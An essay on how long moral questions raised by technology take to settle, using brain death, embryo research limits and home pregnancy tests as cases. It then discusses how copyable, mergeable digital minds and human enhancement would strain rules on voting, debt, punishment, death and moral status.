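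Technology can create a backlog of unsettled moral questions without creating a new kind of ethics. In *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, Tsjalling Swierstra points out that ethics has always dealt with what people owe to each other and how they should live, and he finds it implausible that nanotechnology will add a third field. Ethicists also tend to agree that moral arguments follow a limited number of patterns. These are good reasons not to expect wholly new kinds of ethics, but familiar kinds of questions can still take a long time to settle. Deciding when a patient on a ventilator is dead is a question about what people owe to each other, and it took decades of work.

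### Brain death since the 1950s

Mechanical ventilators, which date from the early 1950s, pump air into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe, so that the heart goes on beating. Some of these patients had no detectable brain activity. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher, describing such comatose patients in 1955, recalled that "we had no language to describe them". In 1957 anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance, and he replied that it was up to doctors to define death. One American newspaper reported his statement as giving doctors the right to do everything possible to keep such patients alive, and another reported it as allowing them to stop.

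Organ transplants made it more urgent to decide when a person is dead. Surgeons carried out the first successful kidney transplant in 1954 and the first heart transplant in 1967. At a symposium in 1966, specialists could not agree on whether to redefine death, and some warned against doing so merely to make transplants easier. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School published criteria for what became known as brain death. According to Nickel and colleagues, these criteria quickly became authoritative, although critics complained that the committee had thought too much about the supply of organs and too little about what death is.

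American law followed about twelve years later with the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law for the states. Under the act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss either of circulation and breathing or of "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". According to Bernat (2023), in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, the Uniform Law Commission, as it is now called, developed the act in 1980 with the American Bar Association, the American Medical Association and a presidential commission on medical ethics. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) dates it to 1981.

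The scientific case for the brain criterion was that the brain keeps the body working as a whole, so the rest of the body soon dies without it. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on a 2025 history of the act, explains that this turned out to be wrong, because the body can live for years after the diagnosis. People who are brain dead can go through puberty or carry a pregnancy, according to a 2022 briefing from Advisory Board, a health care research firm.

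The tests doctors use also don't match the wording of the law. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, reports that about half of the patients doctors diagnose as brain dead still have a working hypothalamus, a small part of the brain that controls urine concentration, among other things. Under a literal reading of the act, these patients are legally alive because they have not lost all functions of the entire brain.

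In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission set up a committee to revise the Uniform Determination of Death Act. The committee considered whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent". A loss of function is irreversible if nobody could restore it, and permanent if it will not restart on its own and nobody is going to try to restart it. The committee also considered what to do about the hypothalamus. One proposal would have defined death by permanent coma and the permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and brainstem reflexes, so that a working hypothalamus would no longer matter. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* called this a travesty, on the grounds that a person in a coma has brain activity and is alive.

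According to an article in Scientific American, the commissioners invited more than 100 people with relevant expertise to take part, and support for revising the act was widespread. But in the autumn of 2023 the commission paused the work indefinitely because it was concerned that people's views of death were too diverse for the states to adopt a new version widely. In an email quoted by Heartland Daily News, the committee's leaders, Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, told participants they would keep hoping that "mid-level principles will become apparent". A few months later, their paper *By Statute or by Common Law?* (2024) still described the effort as paused.

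A newer way of recovering organs has also reopened the half of the definition that concerns circulation. In normothermic regional perfusion, doctors withdraw life support, wait for the heart to stop and declare the patient dead a few minutes later. Surgeons then block the blood vessels leading to the brain and use a pump to restart blood flow through other organs, which keeps them in better condition. But the law requires the loss of circulation to be irreversible, and the surgeons have reversed it. Defenders of the method argue that the patient is dead because blood will never reach the brain again. Critics answer that the surgeons ensured this by blocking the vessels. If so, the surgeons may be breaking the dead donor rule, the principle that taking organs must not kill the donor.

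*An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (Stein, November 2026) describes new guidelines meant to protect donors during this kind of procedure and the questions bioethicists still have about it. More questions may follow from research like a 2022 Yale study, which restored some functions in the organs of pigs that had been dead for an hour (Advisory Board). If doctors could do the same for people, whether a loss of function was irreversible might depend on which machines the hospital owned.

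It took about 15 years to get from the ventilator to criteria that most doctors accepted, and nearly 30 to a model law. The moral question is still open after more than 70 years. Hospitals have had a workable rule for most of that time, which shows that people can apply a rule for decades without settling the moral question behind it.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In vitro fertilisation also made it possible for scientists to experiment on human embryos in the laboratory. People disagreed about whether this was ever acceptable, and if so, for how long after fertilisation. In 1979 an ethics board advising the American government suggested a limit of 14 days. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. Many other countries adopted it too.

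The main biological reason for choosing 14 days is that the primitive streak, a faint line that is the first sign of where the body's axis will be, appears at about this time. Until roughly then, an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to say that it is already one particular individual. A limit set in days is also easy to check. People who disagreed deeply about the moral status of embryos could accept the limit as a compromise, but it did not settle their disagreement.

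The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory also held for so long because, for decades, scientists could not keep embryos alive there for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos developing for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Researchers now had a reason to want it changed, since many organs begin to form, and some pregnancies fail, in the following two weeks.

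In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research stopped forbidding researchers to grow embryos beyond 14 days and instead required special review where national law allows the work. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator recommended the same limit in 2024. The British limit was still 14 days in 2025, because only Parliament can change it.

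Scientists can now also use stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to make structures that resemble embryos, so the dispute is no longer only about where to draw an old line. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel described models that resembled a human embryo about 14 days old after about a week of growth. A limit counted from fertilisation is difficult to apply to these models because nothing has been fertilised. Regulators can't rely on watching for the primitive streak either, because a model might skip that stage and still develop later features.

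Whether such a model counts as an embryo is therefore a question about the concept, and countries have answered it differently. Australia's regulator decided in 2021 that one early kind did. British law does not clearly cover the models, so scientists and lawyers there drew up a voluntary code in 2024. The following year the International Society for Stem Cell Research said that no one should grow a model to the point where it might survive as a living being. That rules out the most alarming experiment but doesn't settle what researchers owe to a model that hasn't reached that point.

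The Warnock committee recommended the 14-day limit on embryo research six years after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation, and the limit became British law six years after that. It then looked settled for about a quarter of a century, though when people agreed on it, nobody could yet keep an embryo alive in the lab long enough to break it.

### A question that took less time

Both of these questions are still open, which makes them natural choices for someone who wants to show that moral questions last a very long time. The home pregnancy test is a useful contrast. The question was whether women should be able to find out they were pregnant without going through a doctor. In 1976, shortly before the tests became widely available, a letter in the *American Journal of Public Health* called for legislation to restrict "such potentially dangerous kits". Many health officials and women's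 magazines implied that users were promiscuous, and many women travelled to another town to buy a test so nobody would recognise them.

Hardly anyone would now defend restricting home pregnancy tests. Nobody recorded when the argument ended, but it can hardly have outlasted the 1990s, so it probably lasted 20 years at most. It ended partly because the doctors' main worry was factual. Early kits were complicated, and once simpler ones were available, people could see that women were able to use them. It also helped that many women still asked a doctor to confirm the result, and that people came to admire women who took charge of their own bodies as the movement for reproductive rights gained support. The same test also gave some women an earlier and more private choice about abortion, and people have not settled that question.

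People can agree even faster. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell. By November UNESCO had adopted a declaration against the reproductive cloning of human beings, and few governments have wanted to revisit it. But cloning a human would have been dangerous, and not many people wanted to do it. The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory also looked secure when no laboratory could keep them alive past day nine. It is hard to tell whether people have settled the question of human cloning or only agreed on an answer that has not yet required them to give up anything they want.

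### Why these histories give no average

One obstacle to averaging such cases for the backlog formula is that the dates are partly a matter of choice. Suppose the question of brain death arose in 1952. By 2026 it had been open for a total of 34 years if people settled it in 1981 and reopened it in 2021, or 74 years if they never settled it. The test of wide acceptance does not clearly favour either figure, because most doctors accepted the criteria while some philosophers never did.

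The starting date is uncertain too. Brey notes that people knew from the beginning that any nuclear reactor would produce radioactive waste, so they could have started discussing the waste before building one. Other problems become apparent only when people use a device. In a reply to Moor, David Sanford Horner doubts that anyone can fill policy vacuums by anticipating them, since forecasters have too little information and technologies have unintended effects. Philosophers and historians might disagree about when a question began if people could have foreseen it but didn't.

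A bigger problem is how the cases were chosen. Nickel and colleagues picked theirs partly because there was enough material and other writers had already discussed them. All three had a reputation as revolutions, and they concede that the cases come from a narrow range of periods and subjects. Questions that people settled in a few private conversations leave little evidence, so this selection was likely to miss them.

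Even a random sample of the questions open today would overstate the average time questions take to settle. Suppose technology raises ten questions a year, and that nine of them take one year to settle while the tenth takes fifty. The true average is 5.9 years. At any given time, however, nine short questions and fifty long ones are open, so about 85% of a random sample would be long ones. Once the sampled questions were settled, their average would be more than 42 years, about seven times too high.

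Studying only settled questions over a short period would lead to the opposite mistake, underestimating how long questions stay open. A historian who looked only at settled questions raised since 1990 would miss every one that takes fifty years. In the same example, the average would be one year.

A better study would start with a list of technologies from a single period, chosen without regard to whether they caused trouble, and follow every moral question they raised until people settled it, keeping track of those still open. This would also give a first estimate of how often new questions arrive, which can't be estimated from a handful of famous cases. The researchers would still have to decide what counts as a separate question, such as whether the pill raised one or five.

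## Minds that can be copied, divided and merged

People who argued about ventilators, embryos and pregnancy tests almost never disagreed about how many patients there were. The early embryo came closest to raising that question because it can split into twins, but only for about two weeks, long before it has memories or obligations. A digital mind could split at any age into any number of copies that all remember the same life, and those copies could perhaps merge again later.

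Moral and legal rules rest on the assumption that no adult can copy or divide their mind, or merge it with another, and on several related assumptions about what people are like.

| Assumption | A rule that relies on it | How a digital mind could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Each person has one body | Prisons punish offenders by confining their bodies | The same mind could run on a thousand machines at once |
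| Each life is a single stream | A promise binds the one person who carries on the promiser's life | After copying, two people carry it on |
| Anyone can count people | One person, one vote | Minds could merge or share parts |
| People have similar needs | Everyone on a benefit gets about the same payment | One mind could live on a fraction of what a human needs, or get far more joy from it |
| People reproduce slowly | Parents may have as many children as they like | A copy might take minutes to make and be an adult from the start |

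Conjoined twins already break the first of these assumptions. They share a body, but the law treats them as two people with a vote each. That precedent suggests counting minds instead of bodies, but it helps only if people can tell how many minds there are. In his blog post *How robots and monsters might break* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel mentions AI systems with overlapping parts, which would be only partly separate from each other.

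### The utility monster and the fission-fusion monster

Robert Nozick described the utility monster in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most total welfare. In Schwitzgebel and Garza's version, from *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), the monster gets a hundred units of pleasure from each cookie, while a human gets one. Sharing a hundred cookies equally among the monster and 99 humans produces 199 units of pleasure, while giving them all to the monster produces 10,000. So a simple utilitarian has to let the monster eat everything, which Nozick thought unacceptable.

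No such creature is known to exist, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think that if engineers can build AI systems that feel joy at all, they can probably build some that feel much more of it than humans do. They add that the problem also affects people who aren't strict utilitarians, because anyone who would harm one person to prevent greater suffering elsewhere may have to give extra weight to beings that can suffer more than humans.

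One way out is to give equal rights to every being that can reason at least roughly as well as a human. The monster then gets one cookie and one vote, like everyone else. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply with the example of a "fission-fusion monster", which can divide and merge at will. On 31 October it is a single AI. On 1 November it splits into a million, and each applies for unemployment benefit and receives a cookie. On 2 November they all vote for the same candidate. On 3 November they merge into one being, which has a million cookies and is waiting for its candidate to take office.

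In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) pairs the utility monster, which is a problem for theories that add up welfare, with the fission-fusion monster, which is a problem for theories of individual rights because they need stable, countable persons. Utilitarians avoid the second problem because they can weigh the pleasure from a million cookies without deciding whether one person or a million people ate them, and defenders of equal rights avoid the first because they can ignore how much anyone enjoys a cookie. Most people care about both welfare and rights, so they may face both problems.

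The utility monster raises a question that people already face with insects, which is whether other beings' welfare could outweigh humanity's. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, put the number of insects at about 10¹⁹. Suppose that moral concern should be proportional to a being's capacity for pleasure and pain, and that an average insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. Insects together then have as much capacity as 10¹³ humans, more than a thousand times the number alive. People have not settled this question, and AI would make it more important.

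The fission-fusion monster is more plausibly a new case. Flatworms can divide, but this being could divide, collect benefits and vote as several individuals, and then merge again. Schwitzgebel and Garza suspect that minds this strange could destabilise human ethics as a whole. Even if the rest of ethics survived, it would still be unclear how many votes and benefits such a being should get.

### Parfit's divided man

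Philosophers discussed divided people long before anyone seriously expected to make them. In the best-known case, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), surgeons remove the brain from a man's dying body and transplant each half into a different healthy body. Parfit supposes that either half could support the man's whole mind. Both patients wake up with his character and seem to remember his life.

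If only one transplant had worked, most people would probably agree the man had survived. When both work, it is hard to say what has happened to him. He cannot be identical to both patients, because they are two people, and one could die while the other lived. Nothing makes him one patient rather than the other. Yet it seems strange to say he died, because that implies he would have survived if one of the operations had failed.

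Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits. The man has that with both patients, so it doesn't matter much whether he is identical to either. People also forget things and change, so their connection to their earlier selves is a matter of degree. Parfit thought this could affect what people deserve. For example, an old man may deserve less punishment for a crime he committed when young if he has little in common with his younger self.

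Other philosophers disagreed, including David Lewis, who held that both patients had existed all along and had shared one body until the operation. If Parfit is right, the man has no reason to fear division as he would fear death, but someone still has to decide which patient owns his house, since both remember buying it.

### One voter and a thousand copies

Suppose that Joan is a digital person with one vote and the same rights as anyone else.

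- On 1 November she makes 1,000 copies of herself, so that 1,001 people remember being Joan.
- On 2 November one copy borrows $10,000 and spends it on campaign leaflets. Another breaks into the electoral register and deletes some of the other side's supporters.
- On 3 November all 1,001 vote. That night a power failure destroys one of the copies that had only voted.
- On 4 November the remaining 1,000 merge into a single mind that remembers what each of them did.

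How many people voted, who owes the money, whom a court should punish and whether anyone died all depend on how one counts people. The table compares counting by body (each separately running program is a person), by lineage (everyone copied from the same original is one person) and by divergence (copies count as more people the more they differ from the original).

| | By body | By lineage | By divergence |
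|---|---|---|---|
| Votes due | 1,001 | 1 | About 2 |
| Debtor | One copy, which no longer exists separately | Joan | Joan, almost entirely |
| Offender | One copy, which no longer exists separately | Joan, including all her copies | Unclear |
| Deaths | 1,000 | 0 | About a thousandth of one |

Counting by body gives the most votes and also the most deaths. The power failure ends one program, and the merger ends another 999 by combining 1,000 into one. Joan would presumably deny that she had killed 999 people, since she remembers being all of them. Someone who counts by body therefore has to say whether merging is a kind of death and, if so, whether the copies' consent makes it acceptable.

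Merging also looks like an easy way to escape a debt or a prison sentence. The obvious remedy is to make the merged Joan responsible for whatever her copies did, which is fair enough if one copy borrowed $10,000. But if all 1,000 surviving copies had borrowed that much, each from a lender who expected a separate borrower with her own income, the merged Joan would owe $10 million on a single income.

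It may not even be clear what counts as one running program. In *New in Draft*, an excerpt from his 2026 paper, Schwitzgebel notes that current language models run across many processors, each of which handles many conversations at once.

Counting by lineage makes the election trick pointless, because Joan has one vote however many copies she makes. She also owes the money, and nobody has died as long as one copy remains. But if the police arrive on 3 November, before the merger, they would be entitled to lock up all 1,001 copies for what one of them did.

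Counting copies as one person causes more serious problems if they never merge. Suppose that after twenty years one is a nurse with two children and another is an army officer, and they disagree about politics. They still share a single vote, and if someone murders the nurse, it doesn't officially count as a death. So the copies in a lineage must count as separate people at some point, and someone has to decide when.

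The boundary between a copy and a child is also unclear. Schwitzgebel imagines AI parents who create an infant by blending their initial settings and adding random variation. Others might pick a ready-made adolescent from a library and adjust it to resemble themselves. Parents could choose anything between an exact duplicate and a wholly new person, so a rule that gives votes to children but not to copies would need a cut-off somewhere in that range.

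Counting copies by how far they have diverged from Joan avoids a sharp cut-off. Each copy adds d to the number of people, where d is 0 for an exact duplicate and 1 for an unrelated person. Joan and a thousand copies then count as 1 + 1,000d people. If d is 0.001 after three days of separate life, they count as two people on election day. If d reaches 0.2 after a year apart, they count as 201.

This method fits a common reaction to death among copies. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a being that splits into five, one of which is killed ten minutes later. They think this seems less tragic than the death of a being with no duplicates. In his later paper, Schwitzgebel considers the idea that a death is more deathlike the more the victim differed from the surviving duplicate. But he is not sure that difference is all that matters. Two duplicates might live apart for twenty years and still turn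 out almost identical, yet if one died, her husband would not feel that he still had his wife because the other was alive.

The formula's result also depends on whether the copies are compared with Joan or with each other. Suppose all the copies move to the same town and take the same job. After a year, each may differ from Joan by 0.2 and hardly at all from the other copies. The formula then counts 201 people, including Joan, if it compares the copies with her, but little more than one person besides Joan if it compares them with each other. Copies who wanted more votes could also add random changes to their personalities. And two human neighbours who agree about everything have two full votes, so anyone defending the formula would have to explain why digital people should lose theirs for being alike.

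How far the copies have diverged is least helpful in deciding who is guilty of the break-in. On the day of the crime, every other copy was about 99.9% like the culprit, but nobody would call them 99.9% guilty. It is harder to say what justice requires after the merger, because the merged Joan remembers breaking into the register and also remembers 999 versions of the same day on which she didn't. A court that jails her punishes the culprit and 999 others who were innocent.

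The speed at which an AI person runs also complicates punishment. Schwitzgebel asks whether one who runs a hundred times slower than a human should get a sentence a hundred times longer. Ten years in prison would feel like about five weeks to such a person, and like a thousand years to one who ran a hundred times faster than a human.

Society could count copies differently for different purposes, just as a married couple can file one tax return but cast two votes. A whole lineage of copies might share a debt, while suffering is counted separately for each body. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, defended counting suffering this way in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. He argued that a copy's suffering matters as much as the original's, just as a twin's suffering matters no less than an only child's. One can accept this and still care less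 about the death of a fresh copy, because each copy feels its own pain but nearly all the memories and plans it loses by dying survive in the others.

Some of Joan's problems have precedents. The rule for joint borrowers applies to much of the debt. Governments already have ways to stop people from moving into a district just to vote there, and a waiting period for copies would work similarly. Schwitzgebel suggests seven years, a typical wait for immigrants who apply for citizenship, but does not think it would be enough. Even if each AI person could split only once a year, one voter could become 1,024 in ten years, and a seven-year wait would delay that to seventeen years.

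Questions about death seem to have the weakest precedents. The law has always treated people as either alive or dead, and even the long dispute over brain death is about where to draw that line. Schwitzgebel thinks copying forces us either to keep the line sharp, in which case death loses much of its moral significance, or to let death come in degrees. He borrows a case from Robin Hanson in which someone who cannot decide whom to marry creates a thousand temporary copies to think it over. If nine hundred agree, the original follows their advice, and all the copies then cease to exist. Whether that is a massacre may depend partly on how the copies feel about it, though if they don't mind at all, that could itself be a sign that something is wrong with them.

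### Fast reproduction and claims on resources

Joan's copies exist for three days. Copies that stay will also need money, electricity and computers to run on. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect digital minds to multiply for as long as each one earns more than it costs to run. Competition could then push wages down to that cost, which might be far below what a human needs to live. Owners would also have a reason to delete older minds and replace them with better ones, so huge numbers of digital people might die within weeks even though they could have lived for centuries.

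Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary", because they think "utility monster" could be offensive. They list nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, including a lower cost of living, faster thought, preferences that are very easy to satisfy, and stronger pleasures. In one of their examples, the energy that one human needs for a month would support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

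*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that the original paper also includes fast reproduction on this list, although it makes the group larger without making any member better at turning resources into well-being. That seems right, but it makes the original paper's conclusion harder to avoid. People who refuse to give a utility monster extra resources may still believe that each of a billion ordinary digital people has an equal claim to them.

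A basic income shows the difficulty. A country that pays each of its 10 million humans $1,000 a month spends $10 billion a month. If 990 million digital people arrive and the budget stays the same, everyone gets $10 a month, which a digital person might live on but no human could. The government could instead pay whoever would benefit most, but then nearly all the money would go to the digital people. They would also have 99% of the votes, which would give them control over taxes and property law.

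Shulman and Bostrom look for fair rules by asking what humans would accept if they had the same abilities as digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit how many they made. They might require parents to deposit enough money to support each child, or issue a fixed number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, the constitution might make them share their vote with their duplicates. If Joan made 1,000 duplicates, each of the 1,001 Joans would have 1/1,001 of a vote. Such limits need not discriminate against digital minds if they would also apply to humans with the same abilities.

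They also propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian should find this almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might not mind much either, because digital minds could make the world enormously richer. If the economy became a million times larger, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times the size of today's economy.

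The compromise has to last after digital minds outnumber humans, and one way to ensure this is to build minds that want to uphold it. This raises the question of whether it is acceptable to design someone to be content with an arrangement that favours somebody else. Many people would object to genetically engineering children to respect their parents' property. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds may be different, because whoever builds one has to give it some preferences, but they don't claim to have settled the matter.

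*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a later list of tentative proposals, says that once someone can mass-produce minds that support any cause, society must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the production of minds. It suggests that closely related copies could share responsibility, just as people answer for what their earlier selves did. It also points out that prison may not deter a copy willing to sacrifice itself for a group, so the law might have to target the group's goals or the creator, who in the election example would be the original Joan.

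*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticizes some of this as too conservative, as if one could adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to beings that don't come in separate units as humans do. The proposal to share votes shows why this worry is reasonable, because it depends on officials being able to tell who is a copy of whom. Once Joan's copies have merged with their neighbours' copies and changed some of their own traits, that question may have no answer.

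### When digital minds might arrive

The best evidence on when all this might matter is *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey that asked 67 people for forecasts in February and March 2025. Eighteen worked on digital minds, 18 on AI research and policy, and 20 in philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields. Seven were professional forecasters, and four claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human.

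The median participant thought there was a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The participants' median estimates for particular dates were as follows.

| Digital minds exist by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Caviola and Saad then asked how fast digital minds would multiply if the first was an AI system created by 2040. They measured growth by welfare capacity, which is how much a group can be benefited or harmed. The median participant expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a thousand humans after one year, a million after two, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. Participants pointed out that once a company can run one digital mind, it will probably have enough computers to run many.

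If that is right, a country might go from its first digital citizen to a mostly digital electorate in only a few years. But a minority expected much slower growth. The average estimate for reaching a billion humans was 89 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

These numbers are rough. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The groups also disagreed. The median estimate of the chance of digital minds by 2040 was about 50% among digital-minds researchers and AI experts, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the professional forecasters. AI has also advanced a lot since early 2025, so the same people might give different dates now.

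Caviola and Saad also considered telling participants how to count digital minds, but they "struggled to find a suitable individuation criterion". One participant thought that current language models might already have experiences, scattered in small amounts across a great many brief moments. The total amount of experience could then already be large, even if there were no single mind that people would recognise.

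### If computers cannot be conscious

Computers may never feel anything. Biological naturalists such as John Searle and Anil Seth suggest that consciousness depends on something in living bodies that computers lack. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel sorts their arguments into two types and finds neither entirely compelling, partly because it isn't always clear what the missing property is or why it matters.

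On the other side, some of Caviola and Saad's participants imagined gradually replacing a conscious brain with artificial parts while it kept working in the same way. They found it implausible that experience would disappear along the way while thought continued as before. A biological naturalist can reply that experience would disappear, however odd that sounds.

If computers cannot be conscious, and only conscious beings matter morally for their own sake, many of the questions about Joan are settled. Few other discoveries could settle so many open moral questions. The power failure would have killed nobody, the merger would have harmed nobody, and denying her copies a vote would not be unjust. A computer that behaved like a utility monster would get no pleasure from its cookies.

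Other questions would remain even if AI systems felt nothing. Such a system could still sign contracts and break into computers, so courts would have to decide who was liable after someone had copied it. The methods they use for companies might be enough, since companies can owe money and pay fines although nobody thinks they feel pain. Parfit's thought experiment, in which surgeons divide a man's brain between two patients, would be as puzzling as ever because both patients have living brains.

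Some philosophers also deny that consciousness is necessary for moral status. One argument starts from John Rawls, who based political equality on a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a conception of a good life. Rawls was thinking of humans, but a machine might conceivably have both without having any experiences. And if welfare consists in getting what one wants, and wanting requires only the right sort of behaviour, an unconscious machine could be a utility monster.

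People may not agree on whether a machine is conscious. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a machine that says "ow!" when someone strikes its toe, claims to enjoy sport on television and professes love for its friends. Leading experts examine it and disagree about whether it is conscious. Society may practise slavery and murder without realising it if it wrongly decides that such machines are not conscious, or sacrifice real human interests to machines that have none if it wrongly decides that they are. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma*, calls this a "catastrophic moral dilemma" and thinks it could arise soon. One response is to avoid building machines whose moral status is in doubt.

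Caviola and Saad's participants expected society to divide over whether digital minds exist and what they are owed. So even if Joan is not conscious, an election official may have to decide what to do with 1,001 ballots. Half the country might insist that a thousand of them are fraudulent, while the other half insists that rejecting them would disenfranchise a thousand citizens.

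## Enhanced people and the settlement of space

Enhancing people and settling space both raise moral questions, and they also change how people reflect on those questions. The election official who has to decide what to do with Joan's 1,001 ballots still thinks like anyone else and can phone a colleague for advice. Drugs, implants or genetic changes could alter how the official thinks and feels, and if people settled around other stars, the colleague might be more than four years away by radio.

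### Whether anyone could rank above a person

A being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, and some beings seem to count for more than others. Most people would save a person from a fire before a cat, and a cat before a rock. Technology that improves minds might move a being up this ranking. For example, researchers would probably test a drug that greatly increased intelligence on other primates before humans. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) points out that if such tests succeeded, the animals might gain the rights of persons, including a right not to be used in experiments. The researchers would then have to stop testing on them.

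Whether anything could raise a person's moral status is more controversial. The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts it. He favours a view, derived from Kant, that people have their status because they can act for reasons and answer to each other for what they do. On this view, anyone with this capacity has full status, and being better at it brings no extra rights. People already differ greatly in how well they reason, and hardly anyone thinks better reasoners have a stronger right to life. So improving someone's reasoning would presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". If Buchanan is right, the settled principle that all persons are equal would cover enhanced people too.

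McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, tests this view with numbers. Most people accept that killing one innocent person could be right if it were the only way to prevent the murder of a great many others. McMahan supposes that everyone agrees it takes a thousand, then imagines "supra-persons", who live longer than we do, can be much happier, and have minds that surpass ours by more than ours surpass those of the cleverest animals. McMahan thinks it might be permissible to kill an ordinary person to save only 900 supra-persons, while it might take 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people to justify killing one supra-person. But McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of the same capacities would not be enough for a higher status, which might require a capacity different in kind from any that humans have.

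In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar (2012) compares personhood to the intermediate class at a Spanish school. The school ignores large differences among students in the class, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. Similarly, all human beings so far might belong to one moral class that is not the highest.

Buchanan finds this unconvincing unless someone can say what would qualify a being for the higher class. Agar replies that ordinary people should not expect to be able to say. If "post-persons" owe their status to some form of reasoning, anyone who understood that reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would therefore be a post-person. Agar relies instead on indirect evidence. Many philosophers recognise at least three levels of status, with rocks at zero, sentient animals above them and persons at the top.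 Since there seems to be no limit to how good practical reasoning can get, Agar thinks it unlikely that every level falls within the range humans know.

This evidence is fairly weak. Animals rank above rocks because they can feel, and on Buchanan's account persons rank above animals because they can answer for their actions. In both cases the higher group has a capacity that the lower one lacks altogether. That fits McMahan's suggestion about new capacities, but it doesn't show that having much more of an existing capacity would ever be enough for a higher rank.

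Agar also argues that it would be wrong to create post-persons, even if they always behaved justly. People kill monkeys in medical research, but would not kill a human subject for the same benefit. Agar suspects that humans have this protection because nobody else involved has a higher moral status. If so, they would lose it once post-persons existed, and post-persons with diseases of their own might be entitled to experiment on humans, their closest relatives. Ordinary people could expect little in return. Research on monkeys has helped scientists study Parkinson's disease, but no doctor would treat a monkey before a human patient. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, Agar concludes that it would be better not to take the risk.

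Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, argues that the comparison with monkeys is imperfect, because people often mistreat animals, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would treat ordinary people exactly as morality requires. If morality requires post-persons to compensate those they harm, ordinary people might be no worse off. Even without compensation, other benefits could outweigh the harm. Douglas imagines a godlike observer of a world with all the present animals but no humans. Adding humans would make the animals' lives worse, but it is far from clear that this would be wrong, because many of the humans would have rich and fulfilling lives. Post-persons might have even better lives, and people who became post-persons could benefit too.

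This disagreement depends partly on whether the goodness of a life is a reason to create it, which people would also have to decide before filling other star systems. It also depends on whether post-persons are possible, and Agar's position makes that hard to find out in advance. Agar says people should defer to beings who reason better, as students of mathematics defer to experts. But by Agar's argument, anyone who fully understood what qualifies a being as a post-person would already be one. So humanity could not get expert advice on whether to create post-persons until it had created some, and they would be judging their own privileges.

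### Judging with an altered mind

Enhancement can affect moral reflection without giving anyone a higher status. Suppose a woman takes a drug that dulls her memory of an assault, and she no longer wants her attacker to go to prison. Or suppose a judge starts taking a drug that lifts his mood, and his sentences get shorter. Either of them might now see the matter more clearly, or the drug might simply have changed what they want.

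A drug's having changed someone's moral judgement does not by itself discredit the new judgement, because ordinary judgements also have causes, such as upbringing and lack of sleep. People trust glasses, which also change what they see, because they can walk up to a distant sign and check that they read it correctly, but moral judgements are harder to check.

*Moral Enhancement* defines moral enhancement as causing ourselves to have morally better motives. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) argues that the only reliable methods are old ones such as education, together with technologies that improve thinking in general, and that targeting moral emotions directly is unlikely to succeed. Persson and Savulescu (2011) reply in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that education will probably not improve people's motives enough now that humanity can wipe out life on Earth. They also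 think greater intelligence makes the problem worse, because it is easier to do harm than good.

Harris was asking which methods would make people more moral, but the same distinction could be used to assess changed verdicts. A new verdict would count as insight if it came from generally improved thinking, and as a product of the alteration if it came from altered moral feelings.

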